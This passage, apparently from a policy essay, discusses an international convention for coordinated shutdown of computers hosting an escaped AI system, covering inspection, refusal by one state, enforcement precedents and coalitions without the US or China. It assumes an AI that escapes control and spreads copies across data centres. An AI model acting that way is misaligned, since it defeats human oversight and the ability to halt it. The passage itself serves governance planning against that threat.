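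A convention could follow the IAEA, whose inspectors check civil nuclear facilities, and leave governments to oversee their own military computers. Those governments would still have a duty to contain an escaped system, and could warn others how it behaves without revealing its purpose. But outsiders could not check whether they had contained it, and a state might label a commercial data centre as military to keep inspectors out. For military systems, the convention would depend largely on trust, as does the nuclear powers' voluntary promise to report weapons accidents.

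### What an agreement adds when a state refuses

The convention could not stop a determined government from keeping its computers running, but the other states would find out sooner. In the timetable for five states, they would know after 50 hours that state E had refused. Without an agreement, they might need weeks to tell whether E was unwilling or only slow. Once they knew, they could block traffic from E's data centres, offer E money, or ask E's rival to halt as well.

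States could also agree on the penalty in advance. Under the World Trade Organization's rules of 1995, a country that wins a dispute can retaliate unless every member agrees to stop it. Downs and colleagues think states would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that time without stronger enforcement. From 2019, however, the United States, which had accepted these rules, disabled much of the system by blocking the appointment of appeal judges.

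The managerial school is surely right that states sometimes break promises because they cannot keep them. A ministry may have no legal power over a data centre, or may be unable to find the right servers, and foreign governments may think it is stalling. Preparation would prevent some of these failures by giving officials practice in carrying out a shutdown and the authority to order one.

The willing states could also act immediately. In the timetable, A to D would halt their copies weeks earlier than they would without an agreement. If each state had the same number of copies, this would stop four-fifths of them. The emergency would continue, because the copies in E could spread again, but the system would have less computing power and investigators would have more time. Each of the four might hesitate to halt first because doing so could give E's companies an advantage. But the first halt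 expires after 72 hours, so each would risk only three days' work.

### An agreement without the United States or China

Willing governments can quickly agree to cooperate. Zeff and colleagues report that when Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, about a joint plan for AI, Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would take part. Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The call that Finland's president published that September came out of these contacts, but it created no binding duties, which made it easier to sign.

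A coalition without the two leading AI powers could still make a binding agreement to halt machines on its members' territory, including data centres run by American companies, which must obey local law. An escaped system would then have fewer machines to run on. Members could also exchange warnings, test the procedures and require a certified shutdown mechanism from any company selling AI services in their markets. American developers with many customers in those countries would have a reason to comply, although some might withdraw their services or move their computers elsewhere.

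Such a coalition could not halt a system in an American or Chinese laboratory, or most of the world's AI computers, even if every European country joined.

If the United States joined without China, the agreement would cover the companies that develop most of the strongest models. But the United States would fear that every halt gave China an advantage, and China would have the same fear if it joined alone. One solution would be for each to accept notification and inspection from the start but be bound to halt only once both had joined. Drafters should not make the whole convention's entry into force depend on both joining. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and three decades later some still have not.
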